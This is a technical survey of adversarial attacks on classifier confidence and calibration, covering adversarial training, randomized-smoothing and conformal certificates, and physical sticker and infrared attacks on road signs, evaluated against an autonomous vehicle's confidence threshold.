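The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when all $K$ classes have the same probability. The maximum is 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for ImageNet. A narrow range of reachable values limits every attack on confidence, because calibration attacks such as maximum miscalibration only choose a value within that range for each image.

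Their theory gives two reasons to expect narrow spans from adversarial training. With two classes, entropy is highest exactly where the label changes, so a model whose labels are hard to change is also hard to push to maximum entropy. Robust models also start with higher entropy, so an attacker must lower it more to make them confident.

Neither reason is enough for a system that acts on a confidence threshold. An attacker who can't change the label might still lower the confidence from 0.99 to 0.6, which is far from maximum uncertainty but makes the vehicle slow down. A high starting entropy means the attacker has to change the entropy more, but it does not reduce how much each step can change it.

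Ledda and colleagues ran 150 steps of PGD in each direction on 8,000 images per dataset, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows six of the 23 models. The calibration columns give accuracy minus confidence, averaged over the bins without taking absolute values, so positive numbers mean underconfidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Average span |
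|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Peng | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli (2022) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, Liu (ConvNeXt-L) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| ImageNet, Wong | 55.6% | 26.2% | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.28 | 2.03 |

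The attack that raised confidence made only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models overconfident overall. The others had been so underconfident that they remained underconfident after the attack. The Wong model had almost no calibration gap before the attack but became the most overconfident of all 23 models afterwards, so measuring its calibration on clean images would not have revealed this vulnerability.

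A model's resistance to label changes also doesn't reliably predict its span. The Xu model keeps the right answer under attack more often than the Addepalli model, but its span is nearly three times as wide. Ledda and colleagues conclude from these results that developers can use existing robust models instead of building a special defence for uncertainty. However, they didn't test any standard models in the same way, so the spans don't show how much of the resistance comes from adversarial training.

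### A narrow span can come from low confidence

The Addepalli model has a narrow span partly because its confidence is rarely high. Its accuracy is 0.86, but its average confidence is about 0.47, a gap of 0.39. A vehicle that used this model and slowed down whenever confidence fell below 0.95 would slow down at most signs even without an attack.

The four top-ranked models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have the same problem. Before any attack, their entropies lie between 0.6 and 1.8. With ten classes, an entropy of 0.6 or more means a confidence of at most 0.89, so practically none of their answers would pass the threshold.

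Temperature scaling can bring the confidences back into a useful range, but it also changes the span. For example, with two classes and a temperature of 1, an image on which the chosen class leads by 1.5 gets a confidence of 0.82. If an attacker can change the lead by 0.5 either way, the confidence ranges from 0.73 to 0.88, and the vehicle slows down in every case. A temperature of 0.5 doubles all the leads. The confidence is then 0.953, enough for the vehicle to act, but the attacker can lower it to 0.88 or raise it to 0.98. With a temperature of 10, the range would shrink to between 0.52 and 0.55. The attacker is equally strong at all three temperatures, so spans are comparable only between calibrated models.

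### What calibration attacks do to robust models

Emde and colleagues ran their four label-preserving attacks on adversarially trained models too. The table gives the ECE for these models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.69% | 9.03% | 9.03% |
| Lower the true class | 23.51% | 11.62% | 12.21% |
| Raise the true class | 21.84% | 7.36% | 8.51% |
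| Lower the predicted class | 25.59% | 13.54% | 14.28% |
| Raise the predicted class | 11.92% | 0.91% | 3.42% |

Adversarial training protected calibration on ImageNet, where the most harmful attack at 2/255 raised the robust model's ECE to 13.54%, compared with 47.23% for the standard model. On CIFAR-10, the attacks also raised the robust model's ECE by less than the standard model's. However, the robust model had an ECE of 20.69% with no attack, which was higher than the standard model's 18.79% under the worst of the four attacks. Adversarial training might therefore harm calibration more than an attack would, at least until the designer recalibrates the model.

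The last row is the most encouraging for a confidence threshold. When an attacker raised the confidence of every answer, the ECE was 23.72% for the standard ImageNet model and 0.91% for the robust one. The earlier limit on selective risk was 0.05 plus the ECE divided by coverage, so a robust model that accepted half of its inputs would be wrong on at most about 7% of those it accepted. This limit is approximate because Emde and colleagues' bins may not have an edge at 0.95.

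This result depends on the model being underconfident by about as much as the attack raises its confidence. With a budget of 3/255, the same attack raised confidence too far, and the ECE rose to 3.42%. If the designer removed the underconfidence by temperature scaling, the attack would start from calibrated confidences and might immediately make the model overconfident. An attacker who knows the true labels can also lower the confidence of right answers while raising that of wrong ones, and the small ECE in the last row does not measure the effect of that attack.

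### Images from outside the training classes

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can pass off an unknown object as a familiar one. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 CIFAR-100 images from other classes, raised the models' confidence on the CIFAR-100 images, and measured how well entropy still separated the two groups.

At a budget of 8/255, the area under the ROC curve fell from between 0.82 and 0.84 to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the six models in this test, so entropy still separated unknown images from familiar ones better than guessing. For the sixth model, Xu, the area fell from 0.840 to 0.348, which means it tended to be more certain about the unknown images. In the same researchers' earlier experiments, an attacker could cause the same reversal in undefended models.

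The attack did less harm when handwritten digits replaced the CIFAR-100 images, but some models did poorly even without it. The Cui model's area was only 0.602 with no attack, although digits look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. A vehicle that relied on this kind of model might treat a poster much like a road sign even if nobody had altered the poster.

### Attacks that the training did not include

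Adversarial training prepares a model for one kind of attack, usually one that follows the gradient to make small changes to every pixel. Grabinski and colleagues tested models against PGD, which works this way, and Square Attack, the random search that changes patches of the image. They checked whether a model's confidence could separate correct answers on clean images from wrong answers on attacked ones. Robust models did well against PGD, where standard models failed completely, but they were only slightly better than standard models against Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models overfit to the attacks they trained on.

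Another possible reason for the standard models' good results is that Square Attack stopped as soon as the label changed in this experiment. Like DeepFool, it would therefore tend to produce low-confidence errors in almost any model.

One model on Ledda and colleagues' list may be far less resistant than it looks. Its average span of 0.149 is the narrowest of all, but its architecture is known to produce misleading gradients, and PGD depends on gradients. They marked the result as unreliable. The lowest known accuracy for this model under attack comes from images prepared on a different network.

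### Extreme confidence can imitate robustness

Bad calibration can make a model look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in language classifiers. If training makes the model extremely overconfident or underconfident, the usual attacks fail because they can't find a useful direction, but the model is no harder to fool. An attacker who rescales the logits before starting the search finds the errors again. Raina and colleagues recommend that anyone who tests robustness do the same.

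Extreme overconfidence hinders gradient-based attacks in the same way that defensive distillation did. It makes the gradient vanish without changing the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

Hesse and colleagues' data contain a case that looks similar. Modern training recipes not designed for robustness raised 19 models' score against FGSM and PGD, measured as a share of clean accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.47. Against AutoAttack, a combination of stronger attacks that includes a black-box search, the score rose only from 0.03 to 0.05. In a smaller comparison of five ResNets, the same recipes also raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.085. Hesse and colleagues instead suggest that the recipes move the boundaries between classes further from the images, but the small gain against AutoAttack makes that hard to believe.

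An assessor checking a supplier's claim of robustness should ask for results from an attack on rescaled logits and from a gradient-free attack. If either does much better than PGD, the PGD result is weak evidence of how far an attacker can move the model's confidence.

### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Other researchers use attacks to improve calibration without trying to make the model resist them. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that a standard model is worst calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack. Bennette and colleagues used the same relationship to find confident errors.

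Qin and colleagues developed AR-AdaLS, a training method that builds on label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the training target for the true class from 1 to a number such as 0.9 and shares the remainder among the other classes. This discourages extreme confidence equally on every image. AR-AdaLS softens the labels more for images that a small perturbation can push into another class, and less for images that resist attack.

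The method improved calibration, including on data that differed from the training data. It is useful to a designer whose standard model is overconfident on difficult signs. However, its training doesn't include attacked images, so there is no reason to expect the calibration to hold under an attack on confidence.

### Training for low confidence under attack

Standard adversarial training asks the network to give the right answer, with full confidence, on an image that an attacker has altered. For a system that can reject inputs, this is more than necessary. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, or CCAT, asks only for low confidence. The training target for an image with perturbation δ is

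$$\lambda(\delta)\,e_y+\bigl(1-\lambda(\delta)\bigr)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|}{\varepsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

where $e_y$ gives all the probability to the true class and $1/K$ stands for equal probabilities. On an unaltered image, λ is 1 and the target is the usual one. At the full budget, λ is 0 and the network should be as unsure as possible. The perturbations come from the attack described earlier, which searches for the wrong class with the highest confidence.

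A network trained to lose confidence as an image moves away from the data may also do so under attacks that the training didn't include, such as larger changes or changes of another kind, and the threshold can then reject those images. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network the right answer only within the budget. CCAT used only small changes to all pixels in training, but it also improved resistance to larger changes, to changes in a few pixels and to altered borders. It kept more of the accuracy on clean images than ordinary adversarial training did.

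CCAT's protection is far from complete. A house-number classifier trained with it had an error rate of 39.1% under many combined attacks, so a determined attacker can still get confident errors past the threshold.

CCAT also makes an attack on availability easy, because it trains the model to give low confidence on altered images. With an exponent ρ of 10, a perturbation of one tenth of the budget reduces λ to 0.35, which gives a target confidence of 0.36 for a classifier with 43 sign classes. If the training reached its targets exactly, an attacker could make the vehicle slow down at any sign with a change much too small to alter the label an ordinary model assigns. CCAT therefore suits a system that can stop safely at any time, such as a machine in a fenced-off area, better than a vehicle on a motorway.

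## Certificates that bound confidence and calibration under attack

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's output stays within stated bounds for every perturbation within a budget. Experiments can't establish such bounds, because a better attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. Most certificates for confidence use randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

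### Averaging the confidence over noise

A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each copy, runs the network on all of them and combines the answers. In the standard version, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), each copy votes for a class. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, averaged the softmax outputs instead:

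$$\bar p_k(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[p_k(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

Here $p_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. The average changes slowly because the noisy copies of two similar images largely overlap. If the average is $p$ for the original image $x$, and the attacker can move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most $R$, the new average lies within

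$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\Bigr)\;\le\;\bar p_k(\tilde x)\;\le\;\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{R}{\sigma}\Bigr)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

The lower bound comes from the worst network that could have produced the average $p$. This network outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the image. The attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary by $R$, which lowers the average to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma)$, the share of noisy copies still on the side where the output is 1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that an attack of the same size cannot lower the average further for any other network that starts at $p$.

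If $p = 0.9$ and $R = \sigma = 0.5$, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the bounds are $\Phi(0.28) = 0.61$ and $\Phi(2.28) = 0.99$. An attacker can therefore change this confidence a lot, but can't lower it below 0.61.

A distance of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by about a third of one brightness level. At 1.74, the distance produced by changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the lower bound in the example falls to 0.014. More noise would improve the bound, but σ = 0.5 already hides much of the picture.

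### What the bound means for a confidence threshold

The vehicle acts on a misreading only if a wrong sign reaches a confidence of 0.95. With $R = \sigma$, the bound implies that an attacker can achieve this only if the wrong sign already has a smoothed confidence of at least 0.74 on the unaltered image, because $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.95)-1)=0.74$. If the correct sign has a smoothed confidence above 0.26, every wrong sign must be below 0.74, so no attack within the budget can make the vehicle act on a misreading.

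Apart from sampling error, the rate of accepted misreadings under attack is therefore at most the share of test images on which a wrong sign has a confidence of at least 0.74 before the attack. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases the starting confidence the attacker needs from 0.74 to 0.91.

The guarantee against needless slowing down is much weaker. A correct answer is guaranteed to stay at 0.95 or above only if its smoothed confidence starts at 0.996 or more. An attacker may therefore find it hard to make a vehicle with a smoothed classifier speed up, but easy to make it slow down. Both guarantees require the vehicle to act on the smoothed confidence, since the bound does not cover the original network's confidence.

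### Using the spread of the scores

A certificate for the label alone would not be enough for the vehicle. Kumar and colleagues describe a two-class network that assigns the same class to 95% of the noisy copies of an input, each with very low confidence. The label is hard to change despite the low confidence. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found that the distance over which a label was guaranteed to stay the same had very little correlation with the network's confidence.

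They also tightened the bound on confidence. The simple bound uses only the average score, so it must hold even for a network whose scores are all 0 or 1. If the scores on the noisy copies are close together, the average can't fall as quickly. For example, if every possible noisy copy has a score of 0.55, the average stays at 0.55 after any perturbation, but the simple bound allows it to fall below 0.5 at a distance of only 0.13σ.

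The improved bound splits the range of scores at levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$ and applies the simple bound to each level:

$$\bar p_k(\tilde x)\;\ge\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-s_{j-1})\,\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_j)-\frac{R}{\sigma}\Bigr),\qquad s_0=0$$

where $q_j$ is the share of noisy copies with a score of at least $s_j$. If half the copies score 0.8 and half score 1, the average is again 0.9. With $R = \sigma$, the lower bound is $0.8 + 0.2\times\Phi(-1) = 0.83$, compared with 0.61 from the average alone.

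In practice, the shares $q_j$ have to be estimated. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. That allowance lowers each share by about 0.006 and the bound in the example from 0.83 to 0.78. They also point out that the method does not guarantee calibration. A certificate can prove that a confidence stays above 0.78 even if answers with that confidence are right only half the time.

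### From one answer to a test set

Emde and colleagues used these bounds to limit how badly an attacker can damage calibration over a whole test set. Their method needs two guarantees for each answer: the label stays the same under every permitted perturbation, and the confidence stays between a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$. The attacker increases the Brier score most by moving each right answer to its lower bound and each wrong answer to its upper bound. The certified Brier score is therefore

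$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[c_i\,(1-l_i)^2+(1-c_i)\,u_i^2\Bigr]$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For example, take two right answers with bounds [0.7, 0.95] and [0.6, 0.9], and one wrong answer with bounds [0.4, 0.8]. The worst-case confidences are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, so the certified Brier score is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.64)/3, or about 0.30. No attack within the budget can produce a higher score on these three answers.

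On ImageNet, the certified Brier score of models with little smoothing roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25. Models with more smoothing started with a worse score, but it rose by less than half.

### Why the worst calibration error is hard to find

The confidences that maximise the Brier score do not always maximise the expected calibration error (ECE), because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose the ECE uses two bins, one below 0.5 and one from 0.5 upwards. At the confidences that maximise the Brier score, all three answers fall into the upper bin. Underconfidence of 0.3 and 0.4 in the right answers nearly offsets overconfidence of 0.8 in the wrong one, so the ECE is only 0.03. If the attacker lowers the wrong answer's confidence to just under 0.5, that answer moves to the lower bin, where nothing offsets its overconfidence, and the ECE rises to 0.40.

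Finding the maximum therefore means choosing a bin for every answer as well as a confidence. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

$$\max_{a,z}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{im}\,(c_i-z_{im})\Bigr|$$

The variable $a_{im}$ is 1 if answer $i$ falls into bin $m$ and 0 otherwise, and each answer must fall into exactly one bin. The confidence $z_{im}$ must lie within both that bin and the answer's certified bounds. If each of 2,000 answers could fall into any of three bins, there are $3^{2000}$ possible assignments, far too many to check.

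Emde and colleagues searched for the maximum with ADMM, an algorithm that improves the bins and the confidences in turn. For 7,000 answers and 15 bins, it ran in under two minutes on one graphics card. Because the problem is not convex, ADMM can stop below the true maximum, so they ran it 16 times with different settings for each model and kept the highest value. A gradient-based search sometimes found values about 0.2 lower, underestimating the maximum.

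The result is an estimate of the worst ECE, not a strict guarantee. It can be too low because the search is incomplete, or too high because a real attacker may be unable to push every confidence to its bound.

The certified Brier score gives a strict limit on the ECE, because the ECE is at most the average gap between confidence and correctness, which is at most the square root of the Brier score. One of the CIFAR-10 models had a certified Brier score of 0.091 at a radius of 0.05, which limits its ECE to 0.30, while ADMM's approximate limit was 0.11. At large radii, the strict limit is hardly worse than the approximate one. Another model had a score of 0.465 at a radius of 1.0, which gives a limit of 0.68, compared with 0.65 from ADMM.

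### How much training helps

To improve these results, Emde and colleagues developed adversarial calibration training. It trains the classifier on perturbations chosen to maximise either the Brier score or the ECE of a batch of images, instead of the loss on each image as in ordinary adversarial training.

They fine-tuned smoothed CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained adversarially, for ten epochs. For each radius, the table gives the lowest approximate certified calibration error among models within three percentage points of the highest certified accuracy, which is the share of images that a model provably classifies correctly at that radius.

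| Radius | Certified accuracy | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | Brier attack | ECE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 51.7% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

At a radius of 1.0, the error fell from 56% to 47%, but additional ordinary training would have achieved half that improvement at this radius and about four-fifths of the improvement at 0.5. The new method shows a clear advantage only with the ECE attack at a radius of 1.0. The gains on ImageNet were marginal. The best variant reduced the error from 23.1% to 21.6% at a radius of 0.05, and from 66.1% to 64.2% at 1.0.

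These figures are too high to help the vehicle much. The limit on selective risk is 0.05 plus the ratio of ECE to coverage. If the vehicle still accepted 80% of signs under attack, an ECE of 10% would limit selective risk to about 17%, and an ECE of 47% would limit it to 64%. The real risk might be far lower, but this certificate doesn't guarantee that.

The certified calibration error figures also leave out inputs for which the smoothed classifier could not certify a label, where an attacker might change the predicted label. At a radius of 1.0, the best models were provably right on at most 38% of the images, and the rest include some of these inputs.

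### Bounds for each confidence bin

An overall ECE can hide a bad bin near the threshold, so a bound on every bin would be more useful. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose one for medical image classifiers that needs neither smoothing nor retraining. For bin $m$, they bound the gap between confidence and accuracy under attack by

$$\underbrace{\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|}_{\text{gap without attack}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n_m}}}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{L_m R}_{\text{effect of attack}}$$

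where $n_m$ is the number of images in the bin, α is the accepted chance of error (0.05) and $L_m$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin.

They tested the bound at a radius of 0.1 against four attacks and random noise. On the eight datasets whose test images resembled the calibration images, it held in 90% to 99% of the bins but was loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 from the measured gap. On three sets of organ scans whose test images differed from the calibration images, the bound for a ResNet-18 held in only 23% to 57% of the bins.

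The bound fails in one bin out of ten, so it is not a strict certificate. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the slope only at the original image, while the confidence may change faster a short distance away. The middle term allows for chance differences between samples, but an attacker who changes labels can lower a bin's accuracy by much more. The method is better suited to comparing models than to supporting a claim in a hazard analysis.

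Even without an attacker, guaranteeing an accurate estimate of calibration error takes a lot of data. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about 10 million samples to determine the error to within about 0.02. In one of its four artificial examples, the usual binned ECE stayed far from the true value no matter how much data it used. Emde and colleagues' certificate applies to the ECE measured on a particular test set, so this uncertainty is in addition to the effect of an attack.

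### Prediction sets that survive an attack

Conformal prediction produces sets of classes that contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a 90% rate, each set contains every class with a score of at least $q$, a threshold that the true class reaches on about 90% of held-out images. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that new images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

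Suppose $q$ is 0.3 and a sign gets scores of 0.6 for "70", 0.35 for "20" and 0.05 for "stop". The set contains "70" and "20", so a vehicle that acts only on single-sign sets slows down. If the true sign is "20", an attacker who changes the scores to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 removes it from the set, and the vehicle speeds up. In several experiments, tiny perturbations drastically reduced coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class.

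Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by bounding how high each score could have been before the attack. If the scores are smoothed and $R$ is half of σ, then by the randomized smoothing bound, a score of 0.25 could have been as high as 0.43. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the 20 sign stays in the set and the vehicle slows down. A score of 0.05 could have been at most 0.13, so "stop" stays out. The method makes the same allowance for images that nobody has attacked, so their sets grow too.

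Early methods of this kind needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image. With fewer copies, the prediction sets grew quickly, and at high coverage rates or large radii they could include every class. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) reduced the number to about 150 in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*. Their method records only whether each copy's score passes a fixed level, and needs only one certificate calculation for the whole dataset.

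Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, showed that a single noisy copy of each image can be enough. Their method, RCP1, certifies the coverage rate instead of individual scores. For 90% coverage under attack with $R = 0.25$ and σ = 0.5, RCP1 is calibrated for a coverage rate of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.9)+0.5)$, or 96.3%, on noisy images. If $R$ equals σ, this rate rises to 98.9%.

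On 5,000 ImageNet images, RCP1 took 2 minutes and 46 seconds with a large vision transformer, compared with almost 6 hours for the earlier method with 128 copies. The two methods produced prediction sets of similar size. However, an RCP1 set depends partly on chance, so it can change if the system processes the same image again. The noise must also be new and unknown to the attacker, who could otherwise choose a perturbation that breaks the guarantee.

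Zargarbashi and colleagues also applied RCP1 to street scenes, using it to mark the parts of an image that might contain a car or a pedestrian. They aimed to miss at most 15% of the relevant pixels. Protection against perturbations of up to 0.06 increased the marked area for cars from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image, and for pedestrians from 18.9% to 25.2%. Pedestrians actually filled 1.6% of the image, so a vehicle that slowed down for every marked area would often slow unnecessarily.

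A simpler approach is to calibrate on images that the engineers have attacked themselves. Qian and Xing (2025) showed in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* that this can keep coverage within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%, over a range of attack strengths. A stronger attack during calibration shifts this range of strengths upwards without widening it. Adversarial training made the prediction sets smaller. The analysis is an approximation for small perturbations, and the experiments used a single-step attack, so the approach offers less protection against an attacker who searches harder.

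### A confidence threshold as a certificate

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) presents the result closest to the vehicle's design. It replaces the compute-intensive certificate with a threshold on the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the image. The method, ProxC, guarantees that, on average, an attacker can change the label and still pass the threshold on at most 5% of inputs.

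To set the threshold, the engineers run full randomized smoothing on a few hundred unlabelled images. Only the images that fail could be approved by mistake, so the engineers choose the lowest threshold that approves noisy copies of them rarely enough. The permitted approval rate has to be below 5% because an attacker can raise the actual rate. With σ = 0.5, the permitted rate is 2.7% of all calibration images for a radius of 0.14, and 0.4% for a radius of 0.5.

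The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Radius | Approved by full smoothing | Approved by ProxC | Approved by ProxC and correct | ProxC false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | none | – |

At a radius of 0.75, the permitted rate is about 0.08%. The experiments used at most 500 calibration images, so the formula gives a mistake rate of at least 1 in 501, or 0.2%, even if there are no mistakes. Certifying this radius with the same method would take about 1,200 calibration images.

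The 5% bound applies to all inputs, but the hazard analyst needs the error rate among accepted ones. At a radius of 0.5, the threshold accepts 29% of images, so the guarantee allows up to 17% of accepted answers to have been changed by an attacker. The measured share was about 1%. Acceptance also means only that the label matches the model's label for the original image. At a radius of 0.14, about 8% of all images were accepted even though the model had misclassified them without an attack.

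### Accuracy, computing time and the choice of budget

Smoothing reduces accuracy because the network has to classify noisy images. Emde and colleagues certified four ImageNet models at a radius of 0.05. The model with the least smoothing (σ = 0.25) was provably right on 66.0% of the images, and the two with the most (σ = 1) on 42.8% and 37.6%. Both models with σ = 1 could certify some images at a radius of 3.0, where the model with σ = 0.25 could certify none. At large radii, models with higher certified accuracy also tended to have worse certified calibration, probably because a large lead for the top class makes the label harder to change but encourages overconfidence.

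Computing time is a serious obstacle for a moving vehicle. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies. A vehicle that ran them one after another at 10 milliseconds each would need about 17 minutes per sign. At that speed, the 2,000 copies in the ProxC experiments would take 20 seconds. ProxC itself needs only 51 copies, 50 of them to choose the label, and these would take half a second. The ProxC comparison also includes LipNeXt-2B, a 2026 network that gives a strict guarantee for each image in a single pass. It was provably right on 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing.

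Offline certification on a test set is more practical and can still give the analyst an upper limit on accepted misreadings. But the vehicle would have to estimate the smoothed confidence from far fewer noisy copies of each input, and the analyst would have to add that sampling error to the limit.

The perturbation budget excludes most physical attacks. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) notes that smoothing guarantees apply to additive perturbations. The perturbation must also fall within the certified radius. A sticker that covers 40 by 40 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 moves the image by a distance of about 35, which is 70 times the radius in the first example. Kumar and colleagues mention a variant of smoothing that certifies labels against patches, but a patch certificate would not cover a sign that someone has turned or partly painted over.

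Text has no natural measure of distance. ProxC approved 70.7% of news articles when the attacker could insert one token, but only 4.5% when the attacker could insert five. A limit on the number of changed words also cannot describe every attack. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models with prediction sets that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. When the models saw other participants unanimously give a wrong answer, the rate fell to between 61% and 74% for three of the four models.

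Designers can sometimes avoid the problem of distance by using a score that the attacker's changes do not affect. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) computes scores for network traffic from a representation that the permitted changes do not alter, which makes the guarantee exact. This is harder for road signs, because an attacker can alter almost everything the camera sees.

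The certificates also differ in how much they depend on the choice of inputs. The smoothing bound on a single confidence holds for any image, whereas the certified Brier score, the certified calibration error, conformal coverage and ProxC's 5% are averages over a distribution. An attacker who can choose which signs to alter will pick those with the weakest protection, such as signs on which a wrong class already has a smoothed confidence of 0.74. The analyst can use the certified rate as P for signs that resemble the test set, but for a sign the attacker has picked, P could be close to 1.

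## Attacks on physical objects and deployed products

Most of the attacks described so far change an image after the camera has taken it. An attacker at the roadside has to change the sign itself, and the change must keep working as the distance, angle and light vary.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. With white-box access to a network, they searched for a single pattern that would fool it on average over many views of a sign, using only printable colours. They applied the pattern as a poster over the sign or as stickers that look like graffiti or abstract art, then photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. The table gives the results for two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, named after their American and German training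 datasets.

| Network | Altered sign | Wrong answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, poster | 15 of 15 | 0.57–0.93 | 0 |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, graffiti stickers | 11 of 15 | 0.21–0.70 | 0 |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, abstract stickers | 15 of 15 | 0.37–0.79 | 0 |
| LISA-CNN | Right-turn sign, poster | 15 of 15 | 0.13–0.52 | 0 |
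| GTSRB-CNN | Stop sign, abstract stickers | 13 of 15 | 0.55–0.99 | 7 |

The vehicle's confidence threshold of 0.95 would have rejected all 56 of LISA-CNN's wrong answers, but only 6 of GTSRB-CNN's 13. The LISA-CNN result is weak evidence that the threshold works, because the attack was designed to produce a particular wrong sign, not high confidence.

GTSRB-CNN made its confident errors mostly on head-on photographs, which show a sign roughly as a car's camera would on a straight road. In all six head-on photographs, taken from 10 to 40 feet, it classified the stop sign as a speed limit of 80 with a confidence of at least 0.95. It classified the sign correctly from only two positions, with confidences of 0.75 and 0.90, so the vehicle would not have accepted the correct label from any of the 15 positions. The stickers also fooled GTSRB-CNN in 87.5% of the frames sampled from video taken from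 a car moving at up to 20 mph.

These networks only classified signs that the researchers had cropped out of the picture by hand. A car needs a detector, which finds the sign in the whole scene and classifies it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection soon afterwards. Eykholt and colleagues answered it the same year by extending their method to a detector.

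*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed patches that follow the edges of a sign. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the patches changed its answer in close to 80% of cases, though less often from further away. The prints were on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, which probably made distance a bigger obstacle. The study also recorded how far confidence fell when a patch failed to change the answer. Such a patch can still do harm in the vehicle if it pushes confidence in a right answer below 0.95.

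### An infrared display that people cannot see

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, mounted a small rotating blade with infrared lights in front of real signs. A camera without an infrared filter records a bright disc or pattern, while a person sees an almost transparent fan. The attacker can switch the lights on remotely for a chosen vehicle, whereas stickers stay on the sign for anyone to notice. The attacker also doesn't need to know the network's weights.

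The researchers filmed each sign for 30 seconds from fixed distances and counted the frames that the network misread. The table gives the results for a full disc of light and two networks trained on German signs.

| Sign | Display | Network | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30 cm | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | 30 cm | ConvNeXt | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
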